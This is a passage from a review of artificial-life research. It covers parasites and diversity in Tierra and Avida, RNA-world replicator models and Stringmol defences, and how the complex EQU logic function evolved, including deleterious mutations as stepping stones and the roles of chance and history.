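Parasites also depended on Ray's rules, which let organisms search their neighbours' memory and run the code they found there. Without that access, a mutant that lost its copy procedure would have died. In *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs*, Taylor and Hallam warned that results from such systems need cautious treatment, and introduced Cosmos, a system based on Tierra. The main difference, described in *The COSMOS Environment*, is that each Cosmos cell can read, write and run code only within its own boundary, so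 a parasite like 45aaa could not live there.

Tierra therefore shows that exploitation can evolve without anyone programming it, provided that organisms can use what others have. The details of 45aaa are specific to Tierra, but Barricelli had already seen parasites among his number patterns in the 1950s, under completely different rules.

### Parasites and diversity

In one of Ray's ecological experiments, adding a parasite allowed more kinds of host to survive. He filled a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he set up the same community again and added the parasite 45aaa, 15 of the 20 host lengths survived. Ray compared this to the effect of a keystone predator, which keeps a few strong competitors from crowding out other species.

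This was a single comparison, and Ray did not establish how the parasite had this effect. A later dissertation, *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, examined the question with predators designed for Tierra. Predators that ate each kind of prey in proportion to its numbers failed to preserve diversity. Several competing kinds of prey coexisted only when predators ate disproportionately many of the most common kind. It is not obvious why 45aaa would disproportionately suppress the most common hosts, since it runs the nearest suitable copy procedure and competes with all the hosts for space.

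When Ray left mutation on, new parasites could have the opposite effect. Ray (1994), in *Evolution, Complexity, Entropy, and Artificial Reality*, followed one population for a billion instructions and measured its diversity with a standard ecological index:

diversity = −Σ p log p

Here p is one genotype's share of the population, and the sum runs over all genotypes. The index is zero when there is only one genotype and rises as the population divides more evenly among many. It climbed quickly at the start of the run and then drifted upwards, with occasional sharp drops. Nothing outside the population had changed at these points. According to the paper's *Evolution and Entropy* section, ten genotypes reached at least 20 per cent of the population during the run, and all the major drops coincided with their rises.

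Nine of the ten were parasites. The largest drops in diversity came when parasites returned after an absence, probably because a new type could evade the hosts' defences. Ray observed that diversity generally recovered about as fast as it had fallen, as the successful genotype produced new variants. This is consistent with the experiment with 20 hosts, because a long-established parasite may help keep a community diverse, while a new one that no host can resist temporarily crowds out almost everything else. The dissertation's results support the point about established parasites, since communities under constant heavy predation were more diverse than communities without predators when mutation was on.

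### Which genome sizes win

All the organisms from 45aaa to the 27-instruction cheater evolved in worlds that favoured short genomes. Ray controlled this with a setting called the slicer power. An organism's time slice is proportional to its length raised to this power. A power of zero gives every organism an equal slice, which favours short genomes. A power of one favours neither short nor long genomes, and a higher power favours long ones.

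Even in worlds that favoured short genomes, small differences in length mattered little. Ray tested hosts of 79 instructions against longer ones, starting with one organism of each kind. When the longer hosts had 80 or 81 instructions, neither kind won, and their numbers settled into a small repeating cycle. The 79-instruction hosts had a clear advantage only against hosts of 90 or more instructions. Hosts of 93 instructions, which had 18 per cent more to copy, died out after about 6 million instructions. Hosts of 89 instructions that replicated inefficiently, executing about 40 per cent more instructions than normal, died out after less than a million instructions.

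When the slicer favoured long genomes, they usually grew gradually to several hundred instructions and then stopped, but in one run they passed 23,000.

Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, were set up to favour neither small nor large genomes. He also let organisms search up to 10,000 instructions away for a pattern, so that long genomes could work. Genomes of 80 to 90 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, genomes of about 400 to 800 took over. After that, one or two lengths would dominate for a long time until a chaotic period began, when sometimes no organism produced offspring of even its own length. Ray compared this to punctuated equilibrium, the theory of the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould that species change little for long periods and then change quickly.

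The longer genomes were not necessarily more complex. Standish (2002), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured the complexity of organisms in a size-neutral run of Tierra and found no increase.

### Shorter and faster replicators

Parasites save time by leaving out the copy procedure, but organisms that kept it also became much faster. In worlds that favoured short genomes, Ray's self-replicators shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22. The ancestor executed 839 instructions for its first replication and the 22-instruction organism executed 146, a 5.75-fold improvement. Evolution was fastest when a copying mutation affected about one individual in four per generation. Slightly lower mutation rates produced a greater variety of coexisting genome sizes.

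The shortest program saves its own starting address as if it were the return address for a call. When it finishes copying, a return instruction sends it back to its beginning, where it measures itself again. The divide instruction is also at the beginning, so it fails on the first pass, when there is no offspring yet, and works on the next. In another run, organisms lost the pattern that marked their end and found their length by measuring to a pattern in the middle and doubling the result.

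Some organisms became faster by evolving longer copy loops. Each pass through the ancestor's loop copies one instruction, checks whether the copy is complete, and jumps back to the start. Repeating the copying steps within the loop, which programmers call unrolling the loop, reduces the checking and jumping for each instruction copied. After 15 billion instructions, one run contained an organism, 72etq, whose loop copied three instructions per pass.

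The same organism, 72etq, had also evolved a way to get more CPU time. In its world, each organism's slice of CPU time was proportional to the memory it occupied. 72etq obtained 72 memory locations for a genome of only 36 instructions, which doubled its slice. Because its copy loop now started with a count of 72, it had to count down twice for every instruction it copied.

Ray repeated the optimisation experiments in four versions of Tierra's machine language. The table lists one organism from each of the eight runs in the fourth version, along with its ancestor. The last column is length multiplied by the CPU time per instruction copied, as reported in the paper's *Complex Structures* section.

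| Length | Instructions executed per instruction copied | Instructions copied per pass of the loop | Total per replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 8.39 | 1 | 688 |
| 43 | 3.33 | 3 | 143 |
| 35 | 3.49 | 3 | 122 |
| 26 | 3.73 | 2 | 97 |
| 24 | 3.96 | 2 | 95 |
| 23 | 4.96 | 1 | 114 |
| 23 | 5.04 | 1 | 116 |
| 23 | 5.09 | 1 | 117 |
| 26 | 5.19 | 1 | 135 |

The longer organisms executed fewer instructions for each one they copied, and Ray suggested that they were therefore not simply evolutionary dead ends. With equal time slices, however, selection acts on the total number of instructions needed to produce an offspring. By this measure the 43-instruction organism was the worst of the eight, needing 50% more than the 24-instruction one. Running the system for longer produced no significant further improvement, so evolution in that run seems to have got stuck on a clever but not especially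 good solution.

The four languages differed mainly in how programs moved numbers between registers, yet the results varied widely. The paper's section *Evolutionary Patterns in Four Different Worlds* reports that the best runs reduced the genome to 30, 57, 37 and 28 per cent of its original length. Genomes shrank gradually in the second and third languages, and mostly gradually, with an occasional jump, in the first. In the fourth, they stayed the same length for long periods and then shrank suddenly. Ray acknowledged that he could not tell which features caused these differences, because he had not varied them one at a time. Sudden change after long stasis is weak evidence about evolution in general, since a modest change to the machine language was enough to remove it.

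## What do parasites do to a population over the long run?

Ray's evidence on parasites and diversity came from a few runs of Tierra. To find out what parasites usually do, researchers needed to start many populations from the same ancestor and add parasites to only half of them. Avida suited this because the experimenter decides which populations have parasites.

### How a parasite infects a host in Avida

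In *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011) used a parasite that lives inside its host. It copies itself like any other digital organism, but then runs an instruction that injects the offspring into a random cell of the world. If that cell holds an uninfected host that performs at least one of the same logic tasks as the parasite, the offspring enters and runs on the host's processor. Otherwise the infection fails. A host that divides loses its infection.

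The experimenter sets the virulence, which is the share of the host's CPU time that the parasite takes. At the usual setting of 0.8, an infected host keeps a fifth of its CPU time, so it takes about five times as long to reproduce. Tierra's parasites took no CPU time from their hosts.

Hosts cannot escape the parasites by giving up tasks altogether, because in these experiments a host must perform at least one of Avida's nine logic tasks to take up the resource it needs to reproduce. The parasites exploit this need, much as some viruses enter bacteria through the receptors that the bacteria use to feed. All nine tasks bring in the same resource, so a harder task yields no more than an easy one.

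### The advantage of being rare

At the start, every host and every parasite performs only NOT, so a parasite's offspring can infect almost any uninfected host. A mutant host that performs NAND instead of NOT is immune to these parasites. It keeps all its CPU time, and its descendants spread. But as they become common, a parasite that can perform NAND has more hosts to infect, and its descendants spread too. The NAND hosts then lose their advantage to whatever type the parasites cannot yet infect. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, which means that a type's fitness falls as it becomes more common. As a result, no type dominates for long, and several coexist.

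The same process can favour a slower program. Suppose a rare, uninfected host performs a task that makes each replication take 25 per cent longer, so it reproduces at 0.8 times the normal rate. If a fraction f of the common hosts is infected at any time, and each infected host runs at a fifth of its normal speed, the common hosts reproduce at an average of 1 − 0.8f times the normal rate. The rare host reproduces faster than this when f exceeds a quarter.

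Zaman, Devangam and Ofria compared 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, each run for 200,000 updates. They measured host diversity with the index Ray used, counting hosts as different types if they performed different sets of tasks. Parasites raised the index by 1.78 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.51 to 2.06), which is equivalent to about six times as many equally common types. This comparison leaves out nine populations that lost their parasites, so it measures the effect of parasites that persist.

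Zaman and colleagues also switched off mutation halfway through, to separate the creation of diversity from its preservation. After another 100,000 updates, the populations with parasites still scored 1.15 higher on the index, equivalent to about three times as many types. Parasites can therefore keep existing types alive without a supply of new ones, as in Ray's experiment with 20 hosts. When mutation continued, it added 0.65 more to the index in populations with parasites than in those without. Zaman and colleagues took these measurements at the end of each run, so they would have missed temporary crashes like those Ray saw when a new parasite appeared.

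### Why hosts moved to harder tasks

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, ran a similar comparison for 500,000 updates and examined which tasks the hosts evolved to perform. They measured a task's complexity by the minimum number of NAND instructions it requires, from one for NOT to five for EQU. Hosts evolved EQU in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. That is not far below the 23 of 50 in an earlier experiment, even though the earlier experiment gave larger rewards for harder tasks and this one did not.

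Complexity also rose a little without parasites. The ancestor performed one of the two simplest tasks, and a host that performed none could not reproduce, so random change could not take complexity below its starting level. Neither this limit nor the advantage of being rare explains the much larger rise with parasites. The first new task was nearly always NAND, which is no more complex than NOT, and hosts could in principle have kept switching between the two for ever. EQU also protects a host no better than NOT does, since any parasite that performs EQU can infect it.

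Zaman and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the parasites retained a "memory" of earlier hosts. Most hosts performed a single task, because each additional task exposed them to more parasites. Parasites often performed four or five, because several kinds of host lived in the same world and a parasite that could infect them all had more hosts available. A host that returned to an old task therefore met parasites that could still perform it. Hosts could escape only through tasks that few parasites performed, and these were increasingly the hard ones, because the easy ones had evolved first.

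Several control experiments tested this account.

| Parasites that the hosts faced | Host complexity at the end |
|---|---|
| None | Low |
| Coevolving throughout | Highest |
| Coevolving, then removed halfway | Between the two |
| A fixed mix from the middle of a coevolution run | Between the two |
| A recorded history of changing parasites, replayed | Between the two |
| One mutant at a time, for 50 rounds | No different from none |

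The experiment in the last row tests the memory explanation most directly. The researchers picked one host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then one parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated the cycle. Hosts and parasites still evolved in response to each other, but there was no population of older hosts to favour parasites with many tasks, and complexity stayed low.

The replayed history is harder to interpret. Its parasites changed over time but could not respond to the current hosts, and hosts reached lower complexity than they did with coevolving parasites. But hosts eliminated the parasites in 30 of the replay runs, including the 12 in which parasites had already died out in the original experiment, so part of the shortfall may reflect time without parasites. The fixed mix of parasites avoids most of this problem, since hosts eliminated it in only 3 of 49 runs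 and still reached lower complexity than with coevolving parasites.

Parasites push hosts towards whatever the parasites cannot do, whether that is simple or complex. When Zaman and colleagues started hosts and parasites on EQU, host complexity fell quickly at first, because the parasites were not yet exploiting the simple tasks. It then levelled off well above the level in populations without parasites, because the nine tasks differed in difficulty and most of the remaining options were hard. In *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, Seoane and Solé (2023) found a related effect without a list of tasks. Their hosts are strings of bits that make predictions about their surroundings, while parasites make predictions about the hosts. Hosts escaped by becoming more complex, even though the extra complexity was a burden to maintain.

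Evolving with parasites also changed how mutations affected the hosts. Zaman and colleagues tested every possible single-instruction change in the most common host of each population. Changes that switched a host from one task to another, without altering the number of tasks, were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference was smaller, but remained, when they compared hosts that performed identical tasks. A lineage that can switch tasks with one mutation is more likely to survive the next parasite, so selection can favour this flexibility even though it gives the organism no immediate benefit.

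### Who can infect whom

The history of a host-parasite community also affects which parasites can infect which hosts. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes two patterns of infection that can arise from Avida's matching rule. In a nested network, the hosts of a specialised parasite are a subset of the hosts of a more general one. In a modular network, separate groups of parasites infect separate groups of hosts. Parasites that add tasks and keep the old ones should produce nesting, while parasites that replace one task with another should produce modules.

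The memory explanation therefore predicts nesting. In a thesis on host-parasite coevolution, Zaman (2014) found that Avida's networks were significantly more nested than a neutral model of network growth predicted. The size of the networks is much less predictable. *Forbidden versus permitted interactions* describes 100 networks that evolved in Avida under a broad range of conditions, each with 1 to 65 kinds of host and 2 to 78 kinds of parasite.

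### When replicators copy one another

All 50 host populations in the 2014 experiment survived their parasites, but in other systems parasites can destroy the whole system, hosts and parasites alike. The best-studied examples are simulations of the RNA world, a hypothetical stage of early life in which RNA molecules both carried information and copied it. A replicase is an RNA molecule that can copy other molecules but not itself, so it needs another replicase to copy it. A parasite in these simulations is a molecule that replicases copy but that copies nothing.

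Copying errors produce such parasites even if there are none at the start. According to *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (2026), theory shows that in a well-mixed population, where any two members are equally likely to meet, the parasites increase until no replicases are left, unless copying is perfect. In *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009) let the parasites evolve as well. Parasites that attached more readily to replicases displaced milder ones, and the well-mixed population died out.

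On a surface where molecules met only their neighbours, replicases and parasites both survived. Replicases spread into empty space, parasites overran them from behind, and the two formed travelling waves that left the ground empty after they passed. Within each wave, parasites became more harmful as the wave moved. But new waves began when a few replicases escaped the parasites around them. Escape was more common where the parasites were less harmful, so those waves produced more new ones, and this selection between waves counteracted the selection within them. Enclosing the molecules in vesicles, small compartments that grow and divide, had a similar effect, because vesicles with very harmful parasites left few descendants.

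Parasites can improve the replicases. In *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) first simulated replicases on a surface without parasites and let their rate of attaching to other molecules evolve. The rate fell almost to the minimum needed for survival, since a molecule that spends less time copying others is more often available to be copied. Mixing this parasite-free population then drove it to extinction. When the simulation included parasites that attached to replicases at least 1.7 times as readily as other replicases did, the rate rose to the model's maximum. These parasites left large areas empty, and the replicases that copied most readily colonised those areas first.

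This second result may depend on details of the model. *Simulating the origins of life*, which treats space as more nearly continuous, confirmed that replicases and parasites can coexist, but the replicases did not become more efficient. More mixing is also sometimes better. In *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off* (2025), survival requires molecules with several different functions to be close together. Some mixing helped bring them together, but intensive mixing helped parasites invade.

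### Defences that evolve in the copying code

The RNA models reduce copying to a few rates. In Stringmol, a system of short programs, called strings, that bind to each other like molecules, the copying procedure can also evolve. When two strings bind, their code runs and may produce a copy of one of them. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) placed 100 hand-written replicators on a grid of 12,500 cells and let strings bind only to their neighbours. Parasites that had lost the copying code appeared almost immediately. The population died out in 12 of 20 runs and lasted the full two million time steps in the other 8. In earlier, well-mixed versions, parasites could cause extinction at any time.

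In all eight runs, the surviving replicators evolved to overwrite their own code with an identical copy before copying their partner. This wastes time, but it also slows the copying of parasites. Suppose copying a replicator takes 60 steps and copying a parasite takes 30, so the parasite is copied twice as fast. If every copying reaction has to begin with another 60 steps, the totals are 120 and 90, and the parasite is copied only a third faster.

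Replicators also evolved a check on their partners. In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues analysed most closely, the replicator's program jumped into the partner's code partway through, and reached the copying loop only if the partner contained an instruction to jump back. Strings without that instruction were not copied and were stuck in an unproductive reaction for a while. New parasites that contained the instruction soon appeared, and the replicators evolved further checks. By time step 1.5 million, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. The most elaborate checks then disappeared, and parasites returned before the end of the run.

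There was no parasite-free control, so the evidence that parasites caused this complexity is less direct than in Avida. The evidence is the researchers' reading of the code, which shows what the checks do, and the loss of the checks once parasites were rare. Other recent models also give replicators ways to recognise or remove parasites. *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* includes catalysts that break parasites down and make the network resistant. Johnson, Croft and colleagues reported at ALife 2025 that hosts that can choose their partners can exclude parasites.

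### When parasites destroy and when they enrich

Avida's host-parasite populations were also well mixed, so mixing alone does not decide whether a population survives. The more important difference is probably that an Avida host copies itself. When parasites make hosts scarce, the parasites decline and the remaining hosts can multiply again, as in Tierra. Scarcity also hurts replicases, because each needs another replicase to copy it. Limited virulence is not enough to explain Avida's stability. When Zaman, Devangam and Ofria set virulence to 1, so that parasites took all of a host's CPU time and killed it, the host and parasite populations still rose and fell in a repeating cycle for 200,000 updates.

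Parasites are most dangerous where replicators depend on each other for copying and nothing keeps them near their own kind. Where some hosts can escape and multiply, whether alone or in a separate patch, parasites tend to favour variety and new defences. This pattern recurs under very different rules, but the defences differ. Avida's hosts changed tasks because parasites infected them through those tasks, while Stringmol's replicators changed their copying code because every parasite relied on it to reproduce.

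The rules also determine whether a population can eliminate parasites permanently. In Avida, free-living organisms cannot evolve into parasites, so parasites that die out are gone for good, according to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*. In Stringmol, new parasites came mostly from mutated replicators, not from older parasites. These new parasites often inherited the code that passed their ancestors' checks, so even a population that had almost eliminated its parasites kept producing more.

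## How do complex functions evolve, and would they evolve again?

Parasites drove some Avida populations to evolve EQU, the hardest of the nine logic tasks, even though it earned no more than the easiest. Eleven years earlier, Lenski and colleagues had found that EQU also evolves without parasites, provided that simpler tasks earn rewards too. They were studying a problem that Darwin had recognised. An organ such as the eye is too complex to appear all at once, so it must evolve through many intermediate stages. Those stages are hard to trace because many of the species that had them are extinct and the fossil record is patchy. Researchers can trace every stage in Avida because it keeps a complete record.

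### What EQU requires

EQU outputs a 1 at every position where the two input strings match and a 0 where they differ, and an organism earns the reward only if all 32 bits are right. Avida's only logic instruction, nand, gives a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. For every task, organisms have to combine nands with instructions that read numbers, move them between registers and output the result.

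Lenski and colleagues set the rewards by difficulty. If a task takes at least n nands, performing it multiplies merit by 2ⁿ.

| Task | Output is 1 where | Fewest nands | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one of them is 1 | 3 | 8 |
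| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are the same | 5 | 32 |

Because the rewards multiply, an organism that performs the eight simpler tasks has a merit of 2²⁰, or about a million. Adding EQU raises it to about 34 million.

The researchers showed by exhaustive search that no program can perform EQU with fewer than five nands. The calculation below uses five, with A = 0011 and B = 0101, which together cover all four combinations of two bits.

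| Step | Inputs to nand | Result | Task with this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 1110 | NAND |
| 2 | A and the result of step 1 | 1101 | OR_N |
| 3 | B and the result of step 1 | 1011 | OR_N |
| 4 | the results of steps 2 and 3 | 0110 | XOR |
| 5 | the result of step 4, used twice | 1001 | EQU |

The final result has a 1 in the first and last positions, where A and B match. Each intermediate result is the correct answer to a simpler task, so an organism that can do only part of this calculation can be rewarded for outputting that result.

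The nand instructions are a small part of a program that performs EQU. The shortest such program that Lenski and colleagues could write had 19 instructions, and it could not replicate. No single mutation in the ancestor could produce even the simplest of the nine tasks.

### Evolution with and without simpler rewards

The main experiment had 50 populations of 3,600 organisms, all starting from the same ancestor and differing only in the random numbers that determined their mutations. Each run lasted 100,000 updates, or about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations.

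In a second set of 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved. These populations went through more genotypes than the first set, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions, so without intermediate rewards even 21.5 million was a negligible sample.

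Lenski and colleagues also tested whether any particular simpler task was essential. They removed the reward for each of the eight simpler tasks in turn, and then for each of the 28 possible pairs, and ran ten populations under each of these 36 schemes. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when all the tasks were rewarded. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, so no single task or pair was essential. Every scheme still rewarded at least six simpler tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough.

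### One lineage, mutation by mutation

The researchers examined one of the 23 successful populations in detail. They traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common genotype at the end of the run, counting a step whenever an offspring differed genetically from its parent. The line had 344 steps, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 18 lowered it and 48 were neutral. Thirteen of the beneficial steps gave the organism a task its parent could not perform, and in six of these it lost a simpler task while gaining a harder one.

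The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Lenski and colleagues replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and found that EQU depended on 35 of them. The organism also needed 22 of the 35 for simpler tasks and three for replication. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor, and the other 27 arose by mutation, 26 of them before any organism in the lineage could perform EQU. A single mutation completed EQU, but only because selection for other tasks had already assembled almost all the instructions it needed.

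EQU depended on 35 instructions, and losing any one of them destroyed the function. It still persisted to the end of the run because it was so valuable that selection eliminated the mutants that lost it.

Most of the 18 deleterious steps lowered fitness by less than 3 per cent, but step 110 cut it by more than half. It destroyed the ability to perform NAND, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype. The next mutation in the lineage produced EQU, the greatest improvement. To test whether step 110 had contributed to EQU or just happened to precede it, the researchers reversed that mutation in the organism that first performed EQU. The organism could no longer perform the task, which showed that the mutation was necessary for EQU in that genome.

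In two other populations of the 23, EQU also depended on a deleterious mutation that occurred immediately before EQU appeared. In 20 of the 23, the mutation that completed EQU eliminated the ability to perform at least one simpler task, and in 20 it would have lowered fitness if EQU had not been rewarded.

### Did the reward table make EQU inevitable?

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex task, EQU, whose simpler components were also useful. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this condition, and that EQU never evolved without it. This is a good answer, because they claimed only that selection can build complex functions where simpler ones are useful. The experiment is not evidence that the intermediate stages of any particular organ in nature were useful.

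In *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) traced the problem to the adaptive landscape, a map of how fit each possible genotype is. Selection can build a complex feature if mutations can lead to it through a series of variants with increasing fitness. Avida's reward system provided such a series. They noted that population genetics can predict how a population will change on a given landscape, but cannot by itself show what real landscapes look like. In their view, artificial life can help by supplying plausible examples.

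The rewards in Avida were also very large. Nelson and Sanford (2011) reduced them in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*. All the tasks evolved routinely with the default rewards, but only half evolved when a new task raised fitness by about 20 per cent. When a new task raised fitness by 7.5 per cent or less, none evolved, and populations lost tasks that had evolved earlier.

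Avida's high mutation rate probably explains much of Nelson and Sanford's result. In the 2003 experiment, each copied instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of mutating. At that rate, a task that depends on 28 instructions, the median for EQU, would lose at least one of them in about 7 per cent of births. A benefit smaller than about 7 per cent could not make up for those losses, even if the task had already evolved. Organisms with lower mutation rates could keep functions with much smaller benefits. The result therefore seriously limits how far Avida's rate of progress applies elsewhere, but it is a weak argument against the gradual evolution of complex functions in general.

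### When harmful mutations help

Barton and Zuidema were less surprised than Lenski and colleagues by the harmful mutations on the way to EQU. In a population of only 3,600, some harmful mutations spread by chance. Because Avida's organisms reproduced asexually, a harmful mutation could also spread if it was in the same genome as a beneficial one.

They estimated how often two mutations should combine when the first is harmful and the second makes the pair beneficial. Suppose the first arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s. It lasts about 1/s generations before selection removes it, so one that halves fitness lasts about two generations and one that costs 3 per cent lasts about 33. If the second mutation arises at rate μ₂, then:

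rate of beneficial pairs ≈ μ₁ × μ₂ / s

In the 2003 experiment, an instruction could change into any of 25 others, so one particular change occurred about once in 10,000 births. If the first mutation halves fitness, the formula gives one particular pair in every 50 million births. A population of 3,600 reaches that number in about 14,000 generations, a little less than the length of a run. Many different pairs could have completed EQU, so it is not surprising that some did. But if mutations were 100 times rarer, these pairs would be 10,000 times rarer. Barton and Zuidema therefore thought such pairs were unlikely to matter in most real organisms. They mentioned some exceptions, including RNA molecules in which two bases must match, so that a change in one is harmful until the other changes too.

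The 2003 experiment could not show how much deleterious mutations mattered in the long run, since it examined only lineages that had succeeded. Covert (2010) tested this in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* by preventing such mutations. Before a mutant offspring entered the population, the software ran its genome on a separate virtual processor and compared the offspring's fitness with its parent's. In some treatments, the software undid deleterious mutations. In others, it tried new mutations until it found one that was not deleterious. Two of the five treatments let through mutations that reduced fitness by less than 1 per cent. Each treatment had 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms, which evolved for about 45,000 generations.

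In all five treatments, populations without harmful mutations ended with significantly lower median fitness than ordinary populations. Preventing lethal mutations made no significant difference, which suggests that the method of preventing mutations was not itself slowing evolution. Every treatment had at least one population that matched the best of the ordinary ones, so harmful mutations made high fitness easier to reach but were not strictly necessary.

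Covert then looked for the mutations responsible. The lineages of the 50 ordinary populations contained 626 mutations that had reduced fitness by more than 1 per cent when they appeared. Of these, 36 had become beneficial in combination with later mutations and were still present at the end. For each of the 36, Covert started 20 new populations with the mutation and 20 from the immediate parent, which lacked it, and prevented further deleterious mutations. The populations with the mutation became significantly fitter than those without it in 11 cases, and significantly less fit in none. In a later blog post, Covert called these 11 mutations necessary for the populations' continued evolution. That claim is too strong, because the new runs lasted only 20,000 updates and excluded every other route that passed through a deleterious mutation.

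The clearest case involved an organism that copied itself quickly but could not perform EQU. A deleterious mutation undid a recent improvement in its copying code and lowered its fitness by 9 per cent. Two mutations later, its descendant performed EQU and was eight times as fit. Without the deleterious mutation, the mutation that completed EQU would have cut fitness by 99 per cent. Covert then started new populations in which no further deleterious mutations were allowed. All 20 that started with the deleterious mutation evolved EQU, while none of the 20 that started from its parent did. When deleterious mutations were allowed again, 13 of 20 populations that started from the parent evolved EQU, and all 13 used at least one deleterious mutation. The improvement in copying speed had made EQU very hard to reach through beneficial and neutral mutations alone.

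Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, also varied the mutation rate. Substantially lowering or raising it reduced or eliminated the long-term benefit of deleterious mutations. Barton and Zuidema's formula would suggest the effect of lowering the rate but does not explain the effect of raising it. Sexual recombination, which can separate a helpful pair of mutations, did not remove the benefit, so the benefit depended less on asexual reproduction than it had seemed.

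### Adaptation, chance and history

In his thought experiment of "replaying life's tape", the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether evolution would produce similar organisms if it started again from some point in the distant past. He thought it would not. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) explains that selection could make outcomes predictable if only a few solutions work well. But outcomes may also be contingent, meaning that they depend on chance events earlier in the lineage, such as the order in which mutations appeared.

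Researchers can measure these influences by letting several populations evolve separately, then using each to found several new populations in a new environment. Travisano and colleagues developed this method with bacteria. Suppose founder A enters the new environment with a fitness of 2 and founder B with 4, on a logarithmic scale. A's three descendant populations end at 5, 6 and 7, and B's at 7, 8 and 9.

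- Adaptation is the overall change, from an average of 3 to an average of 7.
- Chance is the variation among populations with the same founder, such as 5, 6 and 7. They had the same starting point and conditions, so only random events can explain their differences.
- History is the variation between the groups, which average 6 and 8. If selection had erased the effect of the founders' different pasts, both groups would have ended with about the same average.

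Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of Chance, History, and Adaptation on Digital Evolution*, applied this approach to digital organisms called Digitalia. Adaptation mattered most when the new environment was unlike the old one. When the two were similar, populations adapted more slowly and history had more influence.

Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, asked whether the effects of a population's history could eventually become too strong for selection to overcome. They evolved ten Avida populations from one ancestor for 500,000 updates, an average of about 66,000 generations, in an environment that rewarded 38 logic tasks. They took the most common genotype from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates. They used each of these 30 genotypes to found ten populations in each of two new environments,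 and let the resulting 600 populations evolve for another 100,000 updates. One environment rewarded the original 38 tasks and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

After a short history, adaptation had the largest effect on fitness in both new environments, followed by chance and then history. After the longest history, the effect of history was at least as large as that of adaptation in the environment that still rewarded the old tasks. In the other environment, adaptation overtook history within a few thousand updates and stayed ahead, even though the populations had spent five times as long in the old environment as they would in the new one.

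Bundy and colleagues describe the long history as constraining adaptation when the environments overlapped. These populations could already perform many of the rewarded tasks, so they had less left to gain, but they had not necessarily become worse at evolving. They also kept the differences in fitness that had built up between them. In the environment with only new tasks, most of those differences immediately stopped mattering.

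By contrast, adaptation contributed almost nothing to genome length, which had little effect on fitness in these experiments. Chance and history explained most of the variation, and the influence of history grew with the time spent in the old environment, whichever new environment followed. Selection can override the effects of history only in traits that it acts on strongly.

### The same function in different code

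The 50 populations in the 2003 experiment can also serve as replays, since they all began with the same ancestor and the same rewards. EQU was fairly repeatable, evolving in 23 populations but not in the other 27 in the time available. Simpler tasks consistently came first. In every case, the parent of the first organism to perform EQU could already perform at least four of them, and the median was seven. But each simpler task was missing from at least one of these parents.

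The routes to EQU and the code that performed it varied far more. The number of steps before EQU appeared ranged from 51 to 721 across lineages. The first organisms to perform it had 49 to 356 instructions, and EQU depended on 17 to 43 of them. The count of 17 is lower than the 19 instructions in the researchers' own program because that organism had some redundancy, so removing one instruction at a time did not reveal everything it used. The mutation that completed EQU was a changed instruction in some populations and an insertion, duplication or deletion in others. Selection rewarded the correct output however an organism produced it, so many different programs could succeed.

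Evolution can repeat the same route when a replay starts close to the outcome. In Covert's test, 13 populations evolved EQU from the parent genotype, and nine of them used the same pair of mutations as the original lineage. Three used a different combination of three mutations, and one took a longer path in which the deleterious mutation had disappeared by the time EQU evolved. Thousands of generations of evolution before the replay had already determined which mutations could complete the task.

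## When does selection favour robustness over fast replication?

In the runs that evolved EQU, about four in five offspring were exact copies of their parent, so a genotype's replication rate predicted well how many descendants it would leave. At higher mutation rates, most offspring differ from their parent and many do not work. A genotype's success then depends on how well its mutants function as well as how fast it replicates. A genotype with high mutational robustness, meaning that it tends to keep working when it mutates, can outcompete one that replicates faster.

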